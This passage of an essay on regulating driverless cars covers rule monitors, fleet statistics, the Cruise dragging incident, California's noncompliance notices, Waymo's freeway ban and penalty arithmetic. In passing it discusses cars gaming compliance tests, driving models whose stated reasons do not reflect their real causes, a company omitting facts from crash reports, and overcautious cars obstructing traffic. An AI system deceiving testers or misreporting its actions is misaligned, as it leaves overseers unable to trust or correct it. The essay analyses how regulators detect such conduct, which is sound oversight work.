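All of this depends on the car's reports being accurate. Collenette and colleagues assume that they are, but point to Volkswagen, whose cars changed their behaviour during emissions tests. Cheating would be even easier with a driving system, because most Highway Code rules do not apply in RoTRA's emergency context. If a company's cars reported an emergency at every delay, they would receive very few instructions that they could break. Testers would therefore have to compare the reported context and beliefs with camera images, and run some tests without telling the company.

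RoTRA also does not resolve conflicts between rules. Collenette and colleagues noticed that the Highway Code implicitly ranks a police officer's instructions above temporary signs, and temporary signs above permanent ones, but they did not program that ranking. A car that passed a red light on an officer's instructions could appear to have broken the rules until a person reviewed the case.

### A legal monitor in 20 driving systems

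Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, applied outside checking on real roads in China. They divided five legal documents into 310 provisions and labelled each with the situations it covers, using a catalogue of 227 features such as junction types, road markings and weather. They trained a language model to match provisions to these features. For each traffic scene, the program retrieves only the provisions whose conditions are all present, and the model turns them into lists of what the car must and must not do.

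The monitor sat in the boot of each car and compared the car's path with those lists during the drive. The researchers tested it at a national competition on 20 driving systems from leading research institutions. The cars drove on real roads while a computer added virtual traffic, so a car might have to give way to a simulated ambulance. The 15 scenarios combined road markings and other vehicles in ways meant to provoke violations.

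Seventeen of the 20 systems made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings, such as crossing double solid yellow lines, changing lanes over solid white lines and straddling broken lines for too long. More than half failed to give way properly to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles and pedestrians on crossings. Jian and colleagues suggest that many systems treat other road users as objects to avoid, without representing who has the right of way.

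The 85% is the share of systems that committed such a violation, and it doesn't measure how often each one did. The scenarios were deliberately difficult and the cars were research entries, so the figure is a poor estimate of how commercial robotaxis behave. It is better evidence that a monitor can find violations without access to a car's software. Experts confirmed that the monitor's results in the field test were accurate.

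Monitoring would be harder in ordinary traffic because the competition's computer had the exact position of every virtual vehicle, whereas a monitor on a public road would need good sensors of its own. The program also interprets the law imperfectly. On a separate set of Chinese traffic scenes, its lists scored 0.73 for required behaviour and 0.77 for forbidden behaviour, where 1 means the same wording as lists written by people. Those scores were roughly double the next best method's, but a regulator would still want a lawyer to check the lists before relying on them.

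Like speed and location data, the monitor's results show that a car broke a rule but not why. Jian and colleagues themselves want future systems to allow for justifiable, temporary departures from the rules.

### A pattern across a fleet

A single crossing rarely reveals a motive, but thousands of them might. Suppose a regulator has decision records for 2,000 solid-line crossings by one company's cars, and 20% of the fleet's driving takes place on trips that are running late. If lateness plays no part, about 20% of the crossings, or 400, should fall on late trips. The actual number will vary by chance. If the crossings are independent of each other, the standard deviation, which measures the usual size of that variation, is:

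*√(2,000 × 0.2 × 0.8) ≈ 18*

Suppose the regulator counts 520 crossings on late trips, which is 120 more than expected, or 6.7 standard deviations. Chance alone would produce an excess this large in fewer than one in a billion samples, so the regulator should investigate.

It has not yet proved abuse, because late trips may meet more obstructions. Heavy traffic and badly parked vans both make trips late and give cars honest reasons to cross a line. The regulator therefore needs to know how many obstructions the cars met, including those where they waited. Suppose there were 10,000:

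| | Late trips | Other trips |
|---|---|---|
| Solid-line crossings | 520 | 1,480 |
| Obstructions met, first possibility | 2,600 | 7,400 |
| Share of obstructions passed by crossing | 20% | 20% |
| Obstructions met, second possibility | 2,000 | 8,000 |
| Share of obstructions passed by crossing | 26% | 18.5% |

Under the first possibility, late cars crossed no more readily than others, so the suspicion disappears. Under the second, they met obstructions no more often than other cars but crossed more often when they did. The regulator would then compare similar obstructions, to check that late cars had not met worse ones. It should use how late the car was when it reached the obstruction, because a long wait behind a van can make a punctual trip late.

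The crossings may not be independent either. One abandoned lorry could lead ten cars to cross the same line in an hour, all of them late because of the same jam. If all the crossings came in groups of ten like this, the standard deviation would rise to about 57 and the excess would be only 2.1 standard deviations, which is still worth checking but much less striking. The regulator could count each obstruction once, however many cars passed it.

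The test also misses a company that abuses discretion on every trip. If its cars cross solid lines whenever doing so saves ten seconds, whether or not the trip is late, about 20% of the crossings will still happen on late trips. The regulator would have to compare the company's overall crossing rate with those of other fleets on the same streets, or examine how much time each crossing saved.

### Stated reasons and real causes

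Manalu and colleagues found that the reasons driving models give are only weakly tied to their paths, so reading the reason in each record would be simpler but unreliable. A model may write "nudge left because a lorry blocks the lane" because sentences like that usually accompany such a path in its training data. The record would then hide the real cause, even if no one intended to deceive.

Investigators can test a written reason by replaying the recorded crossing in simulation, with the same software version but without the lorry. If the car still crosses the line, the lorry was probably not the cause, though a second obstacle could have had the same effect. They can then restore the lorry and change only the trip's status, from six minutes late to on time. If the car now waits, lateness influenced the choice, even if the written reason doesn't mention it. The same result over many scenes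 would be much stronger evidence of abuse than the fleet count alone.

The company could reply that its planner never receives the schedule. Investigators could check this by examining the planner's inputs, which is easier than interpreting the network. If the company is right, investigators should look at the people who can see the schedule, including remote assistants.

An assistant's reasons need a different check, because an auditor cannot replay a person's decision. The auditor could pick approvals marked "obstruction" at random and look for the obstruction in the images. If 5% of the labels were false, a sample of 100 would have a more than 99% chance of containing at least one false label. A false label might be a mistake, so the auditor would also need to check whether the errors clustered in busy periods or with particular staff.

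### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Good records are of little use if the company holding them does not disclose what they contain. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. Its software wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

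Cruise staff knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. According to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise later hired to investigate, the staff tried to play the full video instead of describing what happened, but the internet connection was poor and they did not mention the dragging. Cruise's first written reports to NHTSA also left it out. Journalists saw a clip that ended before the car moved off again.

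California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, in part because it found that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped driverless trips across the country and recalled 950 cars, and its chief executive resigned in November. The financial penalties came later:

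- In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission approved a penalty of $112,500 for withholding information.
- In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million over its incomplete crash reports.
- In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. Prosecutors deferred the case on condition that the company kept to the agreement.

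General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that Cruise's leaders had set out to mislead them. The company's later admission makes the written report harder to excuse. The pullover looks like misjudgement, since the software misread the crash and made a normally safe manoeuvre. Leaving the pullover out of the report was an abuse because it hid how the car had behaved.

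Cruise had the video, so a better recorder would not have solved this problem. Regulators needed a right to receive the whole file promptly, without relying on a meeting or a summary. For serious events, the car could send its record to the company and an independent store at the same time. With that arrangement, NHTSA could have compared Cruise's written account with the video straight away.

Another safeguard is needed against editing and deletion. A computer can calculate a short code, called a hash, from a file, and changing even one frame of a video produces a different hash. If the company sent the regulator the serial number and hash of every record each day, it could keep the files but could not alter one unnoticed. A gap in the serial numbers would reveal a deletion. Hashes do not show that a record was accurate when the car made it, so regulators would still need to check some records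 against outside evidence such as street cameras.

### Privacy and trade secrets

Storing more records also means storing more information about people who did nothing wrong. A decision record combines a time and place with images of the street, and may reveal where a passenger was going. ITU's group thought that investigating the collision would probably be a lawful reason to use Molly's data, but that companies would have to take particular care because she is a child. If they needed consent, her guardians would have to give it.

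The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation recommended that cars anonymise faces as soon as they capture them. This would remove little that investigators need for most questions about discretion, since they can still see a uniform, a raised arm or a stalled van with every face blurred. The record can also show how many minutes late the trip was running without naming the passenger or the destination. Companies could delete the images from uneventful crossings after a few months and keep the other fields for longer, so regulators could still run the fleet test. The Centre also wanted the Home Office to clarify how the law on investigatory powers applies to these companies, which matters because footage stored for road safety could be useful to the police for other purposes.

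Companies may object that the records would expose their technology to competitors. ITU's group expected some resistance on these grounds and pointed to aviation, where manufacturers and airlines share incident data after removing details that identify who was involved. Much of the checking described here does not require trade secrets. RoTRA works without source code, and the fleet test needs only counts of trips, obstructions and crossings. Replaying a scene requires the company's software, but testers could run it on the company's computers under a regulator's supervision and take away only the results.

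A regulator could keep settings and images confidential and still publish how often each fleet crosses solid lines per 1,000 obstructions. The Centre recommended that the regulator define one format for safety data across the industry. Without a common format, each company could define "obstruction" in its own way, and the cars of the company with the loosest definition would appear to cross solid lines least often.

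## Who answers for abuse, and do the penalties deter it?

Even a complete decision record achieves little if the law gives the police nobody to penalise. California had this problem until July 2026. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno saw a driverless Waymo make an illegal U-turn and stopped it, but they had no driver to cite.

The Los Angeles Times' *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that under the old law, citations for moving violations had to go to a licensed person and applied to that person's licence. Parking tickets did not depend on a driver, and the car news site AutoSpies notes that police could already issue them to driverless cars. Waymo could therefore be fined more than $100 when one of its cars stopped briefly at a bus stop, but nothing when one ran a red light in front of an officer. The gap came from the wording of state law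 rather than from driverless cars themselves, since Waymo's school bus fault had led to 12 citations elsewhere.

### The notice of noncompliance

California's legislature created a substitute for the traffic ticket in 2024, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted the detailed rules on 28 April 2026. Since 1 July, officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, a term that includes companies such as Waymo that fit driving systems to other firms' cars. The California DMV's regulations for cars in public service set out the process:

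1. The officer writes down the alleged violation, its date, time and place, and the number plate, and confirms that the automated system was engaged.
2. After a traffic stop, the officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers or gives it to a company representative who comes to the scene. If there was no stop, the officer sends copies to the company and the DMV within 72 hours of the incident.
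3. The company submits the notice to the DMV within 72 hours of receiving it. If the officer has requested priority review because the driving looked dangerous, the company has 24 hours.
4. The DMV reviews the incident and may ask the company for sensor data, camera footage, and the steering and braking commands.
5. If the company can't correct the problem, or the violations continue, the DMV may restrict or suspend its permit.

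California's rules don't require an officer who issues a noncompliance notice after a traffic stop to send the DMV a copy, so the department may depend on the company to report its own violation. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) warns that missing either reporting deadline can lead to the restriction, suspension or revocation of a driverless permit. But that threat works only if the DMV learns that the notice exists. Sending the DMV a copy of every notice would close this loophole with little extra work.

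The notice carries no fine. The DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), says that police can now "cite" companies, which makes the notice sound more like a ticket than it is. The car site Wheelfront more accurately calls it a formal complaint. A person interviewed for ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* argued that a fine matters less than what happens afterwards. That is reasonable if the DMV regularly acts on notices, but outsiders can't yet check whether it does. The DMV requires companies to report notices, but it appears not to have published how many police have issued.

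### Safety as the only excuse

An officer who sees a car cross a solid line may not know why it crossed, but California's rules limit which reasons justify it. To get a permit for public service, a company must certify that its system is designed to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its occupants or other road users. The exception covers swerving around a child but not taking a shortcut only to save time.

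California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* lets a driverless heavy lorry use a temporary alternative route only if it needs to keep moving for safety, and "not for the purpose of continuing the movement for a commercial reason". Few traffic rules distinguish so directly between using discretion and abusing it. The DMV would still need evidence of why the lorry took the route, such as the remote assistant's instructions and the lorry's delivery schedule.

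The DMV can ask for such evidence in a preliminary information notice, its first formal request for details. It can ask the company to identify every incident of the same type, with the contributing factors, the software version and any repairs. One officer's observation can therefore lead to an inquiry into the whole fleet. A credible complaint from the public or a video posted online can also prompt an inquiry.

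However, the DMV can only obtain data that the company has kept. Companies must store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision and keep it for three years. The rule on notices has no similar requirement for a violation that harms nobody, so a company could lawfully delete the most useful data before the DMV asks for it.

### Penalties short of a suspension

Companies have little reason to fear a penalty that the regulator considers too severe to use. Until 2026, California's DMV could only suspend or revoke a company's permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) says the DMV had acted against only two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions in August 2023, the DMV did not want to shut the service down, so it negotiated a voluntary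 50% cut in the fleet.

The new rules let the DMV impose such a cut. It can also limit where, when, how fast and in what weather a company's cars drive, or require a person on board. To get a restriction lifted, the company has to submit data showing how it has dealt with the problem. The DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice before suspending a permit, but it can act immediately if the cars pose an imminent hazard or the company has misrepresented safety information.

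### Emergency zones and remote staff

The rules also let police, firefighters and other emergency officials keep driverless cars away from an incident. An official sends the company a message describing the area, and within two minutes the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The company may lose its permit if its cars enter anyway. Cars that never reach the scene don't need to recognise flares or hand signals there. But someone has to send the message, which is difficult in the first moments of an emergency. A traffic break may also move along the freeway faster than an official can describe its location.

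If a car is already in the way, emergency crews must be able to reach the company's remote staff within 30 seconds, through a dedicated phone line or a voice link in the car. Staff must be able to immobilise the car, move it as the crew directs, or let a member of the crew move it. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes a bill in Congress that would impose similar duties nationally, with civil penalties for companies that breach them.

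California regulates two kinds of remote worker. A remote driver, who steers or brakes the car from elsewhere, needs a state permit and a clean recent driving record, and the company has to give the DMV each remote driver's name. A remote assistant needs a valid driving licence and training for each type of request. The rules do not say that the licence must be American, so they appear not to restrict Waymo's use of assistants in the Philippines.

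The company must keep a list of which assistants are qualified for which requests, but the rules on assistants do not require it to record who approved each manoeuvre. Those rules also set no personal penalty for an assistant who falsely enters "obstruction" to clear a backlog. The company must remove anyone who no longer meets the requirements, so discipline remains mostly with the employer. Supporters of strict obedience want a named person to answer for each exception, but these rules do not provide one.

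### The freeway ban

The freeway ban on Waymo is the hardest test of the new powers so far. The ban became public on 17 November 2026, the date on many reports, but *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) cites a DMV email that gives the effective date as 11 November. The department therefore acted six days after three Waymos entered a closed section of Highway 101, and five days after another tried to pass a police traffic break.

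The legal ground was an imminent hazard, which under California's rules means "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury" may occur unless the state restricts the cars before it finishes investigating. In KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026), DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman cited repeated entries into construction zones where people were working. Waymo stressed that the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or collisions. That is relevant to how great the danger was, but it isn't a complete answer, because the rule concerns what could happen next.

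*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the freeway ban covers both public service and driverless testing. Waymo can still test on freeways with trained people at the wheel and carry passengers on city streets. It had five days to request a hearing, which the state would have to hold within 21 days of the request, but a request would not suspend the ban. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken effective corrective action, and Potter reports that the DMV has given no timetable. By early December, the department had not announced an end to the ban.

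The ban shows that the state can now act quickly and restrict the cars only where they have failed. Under the old rules, the DMV would have had to suspend Waymo's whole service or negotiate. But Groveman said the November incidents followed restrictions and corrective measures introduced after similar incidents on 18 May, so the state's milder response had not been enough. The public explanation doesn't show whether police notices played a part in the decision.

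This case is weaker evidence about deterrence. Waymo had already lost several weeks of freeway business in 2026 and had a strong reason to keep its cars out of construction zones, yet its software updates did not keep them out. A penalty can't make a company prevent an error it doesn't know how to prevent, but it can make the company test for longer before returning to the freeway, or stay off until it has a remedy. Nothing published so far suggests that Waymo's cars entered closed lanes to save time, so the ban seems to protect against misjudgement rather than punish abuse.

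### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires responsibility for a self-driving car to be assigned before the car goes on the road. Each authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. A vehicle that travels without a user-in-charge also needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys. Police who stopped an empty car for an illegal U-turn could therefore report at least one company.

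The Act gives the user-in-charge immunity from prosecution for how the car drives itself, as the Law Commissions recommended. The user can lose that immunity if they ignore a proper request to take over and the time allowed runs out. They remain responsible for matters other than the driving, such as insurance.

The British government can order a company to correct a problem, make amends to people affected, or pay a monetary penalty. It can also suspend or withdraw an authorisation. The monetary penalty gives Britain a response between a formal complaint and a limit on the service, which California's notice doesn't provide. But California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi companies alongside the DMV, can fine them, as it did when Cruise withheld information.

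British law treats dishonesty about safety more severely. A company commits a crime if it gives false or misleading safety information or withholds information it should have provided, and a more serious one if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. These offences could cover a developer that hid a setting that made cars more willing to cross solid lines when running late. A developer that reported the setting honestly could still be penalised for it, but not convicted of these offences.

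These powers are untested in practice because the government has not yet finished the detailed regulations. Britain has the fuller set of penalties in law, but only California has used penalties against a large commercial fleet.

### Compensation

Victims can also claim damages, whether or not a regulator acts. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay first when an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, so the victim does not have to prove a software defect to be compensated. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. California requires companies that test automated cars to show they can pay $5 million in damages.

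Even when victims sue, damages can be too small to deter abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet's illegal crossings lead to one claim of $200,000 for every million crossings. The expected cost is 20 cents per crossing. If each crossing saves the company $1, it still profits after paying every victim in full. Insurance further weakens the incentive to stop unless the insurer raises the company's premiums. The state needs a penalty for the breach itself to stop this kind of abuse.

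### What a $115 ticket deters

In the simplest model, a penalty deters a company when:

*chance of detection × size of penalty > gain from the breach*

Herger (2026), in *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months*, relays a report by the local news site Gazetteer that Waymo received 8,309 parking tickets in San Francisco between January 2025 and 17 July 2026. The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. If an illegal stop saves a robotaxi two minutes, and the robotaxi's time is worth $30 an hour, the stop is worth $1 to the company. The fine would then deter illegal stops only if the city detected more than about 0.9% of them, or one in 115.

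| Gain from each breach | Detection needed with a $115 fine | Detection needed with a $1,000 fine |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 0.4% | 0.05% |
| $1 | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| $5 | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| $20 | 17.4% | 2% |

Nobody has published the city's detection rate, but the total fines can be compared with what Waymo might have gained from illegal stops. If each illegal stop was worth $1 to Waymo, it would have gained more than it paid in fines if its cars had made more than about 957,000 of them. The California State Assembly reports that Waymo was making over a million trips a month across the state by September 2025. If 6 million of its trips during the period were in San Francisco, which is only an assumption, its cars made about 12 million stops there to pick up or drop off passengers. The fines would then have exceeded the gains only if fewer than about 8% of those stops were illegal.

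The fines amount to about $1.40 per car per day when spread over the roughly 1,200 cars that Waymo now runs in the Bay Area. The average was higher because the fleet was smaller for part of the period, but this still looks like a modest operating cost. One painful ticket might stop a human driver from parking illegally, but a company that makes millions of stops can predict its fines and budget for them.

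The ticket counts don't suggest that penalties strongly deter Waymo, but they don't rule it out. Waymo received 589 tickets in 2024, 4,178 in 2025 and 4,131 in the first six and a half months of 2026. The service was growing, so tickets per trip may have risen much less or even fallen. The locations are more informative, because Waymo received 577 tickets at one address near Fisherman's Wharf and another 369 two blocks away, and it could have programmed its cars to avoid those addresses once tickets began to accumulate. Most of its Austin tickets also came from one repeated behaviour, according to Carscoops' *64 Of Waymo's 83 Austin Tickets Came From One Parking Habit* (2026).

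Herger blames San Francisco more than Waymo. He argues that legal space at the kerb is so scarce that robotaxis can hardly avoid stopping illegally unless they leave passengers too far from their destinations. He has a point, especially about passengers who can't walk far, and the city could provide more places to stop. But the most common offence, with 2,038 tickets, was stopping in zones reserved for transit vehicles, and most passengers could reasonably be expected to walk a short distance to keep those zones clear. Whatever the cause, Waymo kept getting tickets at the same addresses, which suggests that the fines did not give it enough reason to change where its cars stopped.

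Even a larger fine would work only if someone at the company used the tickets to correct the cars. *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes a video of a Waymo driving around San Francisco with a parking ticket still on its windscreen.

### The threat to a permit

For a moving violation in California, the fine in the formula is zero, so deterrence depends on the threat to the company's permit. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fleet takes an illegal shortcut a million times a year and saves 50 cents each time, or $500,000 in total. If the DMV's response would cost the company $5 million, the threat deters the company when the chance of that response is above 10% a year. Before 2026, a company could reasonably have put the chance much lower, since the DMV had acted against only two companies in eight years. The freeway ban has probably raised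 that estimate.

The threat of losing a permit has an advantage over a fixed fine because the loss grows with the business. A fleet with ten times as many passengers loses far more when it has to stop. But the same growth can make the threat less believable. If many people rely on robotaxis, a regulator may hesitate to withdraw them over shortcuts that have hurt nobody.

A narrower restriction would be easier to use. If a company's cars crossed solid lines to save time, the DMV could reduce the number of cars the company may run in the affected area until it corrected the software. The DMV might also require a remote assistant to approve every crossing, since the regulations do not limit it to the listed restrictions. Either measure would reduce the company's gain from the abuse without taking all its cars off the road.

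Better records would also reduce the need for heavy penalties. If decision records revealed nearly every illegal crossing, a fine slightly larger than the gain would be enough. If police caught only one crossing in 10,000, the fine would have to exceed $10,000 to deter a crossing that gains the company $1. A fine that large would seem unfair to a company caught once for an honest mistake.

### Overcaution and concealment

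Critics of harsh penalties worry that developers would make cars too cautious. Suppose a wrongful crossing costs a company $10,000, and its car calculates a 99% chance that crossing to pass a stalled van is lawful. The expected penalty is $100. If passing the van saves the company only $1, the car will wait, even with a long queue or an ambulance behind it, because the delay mostly harms other people.

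This is a good reason to penalise needless obstruction too, rather than to leave illegal shortcuts unpunished. California has begun to collect some of the evidence. Companies must file quarterly reports on every driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and needs a person to drive or retrieve it, including how long it was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a car that waits ten minutes behind a van and then drives on by itself does not count, so an overcautious fleet could delay many people without appearing in these reports.

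Harsh penalties can also encourage companies to hide what happened. Suppose a company that reports a dangerous error faces a restriction that costs it $10 million, while one that hides the error has a 20% chance of being caught. Being caught would have to cost more than $50 million in total for reporting to be cheaper. If reporting cost only $1 million, that threshold would be $5 million. Cruise was fined about $2.1 million for its incomplete and false reports, probably much less than it lost when it had to stop its driverless service.

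A regulator can reduce the temptation to hide misjudgements by treating those reported promptly with leniency and punishing false reports severely. California's power to suspend a permit immediately for misrepresenting safety information supports that approach, as do Britain's criminal offences. Leniency should not extend to a company that reports the same error every month without fixing it. The regulator should still be able to take dangerous cars off the road while a company works on a repair. Britain's Act also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents without assigning blame, so engineers have less reason to fear explaining an honest mistake.
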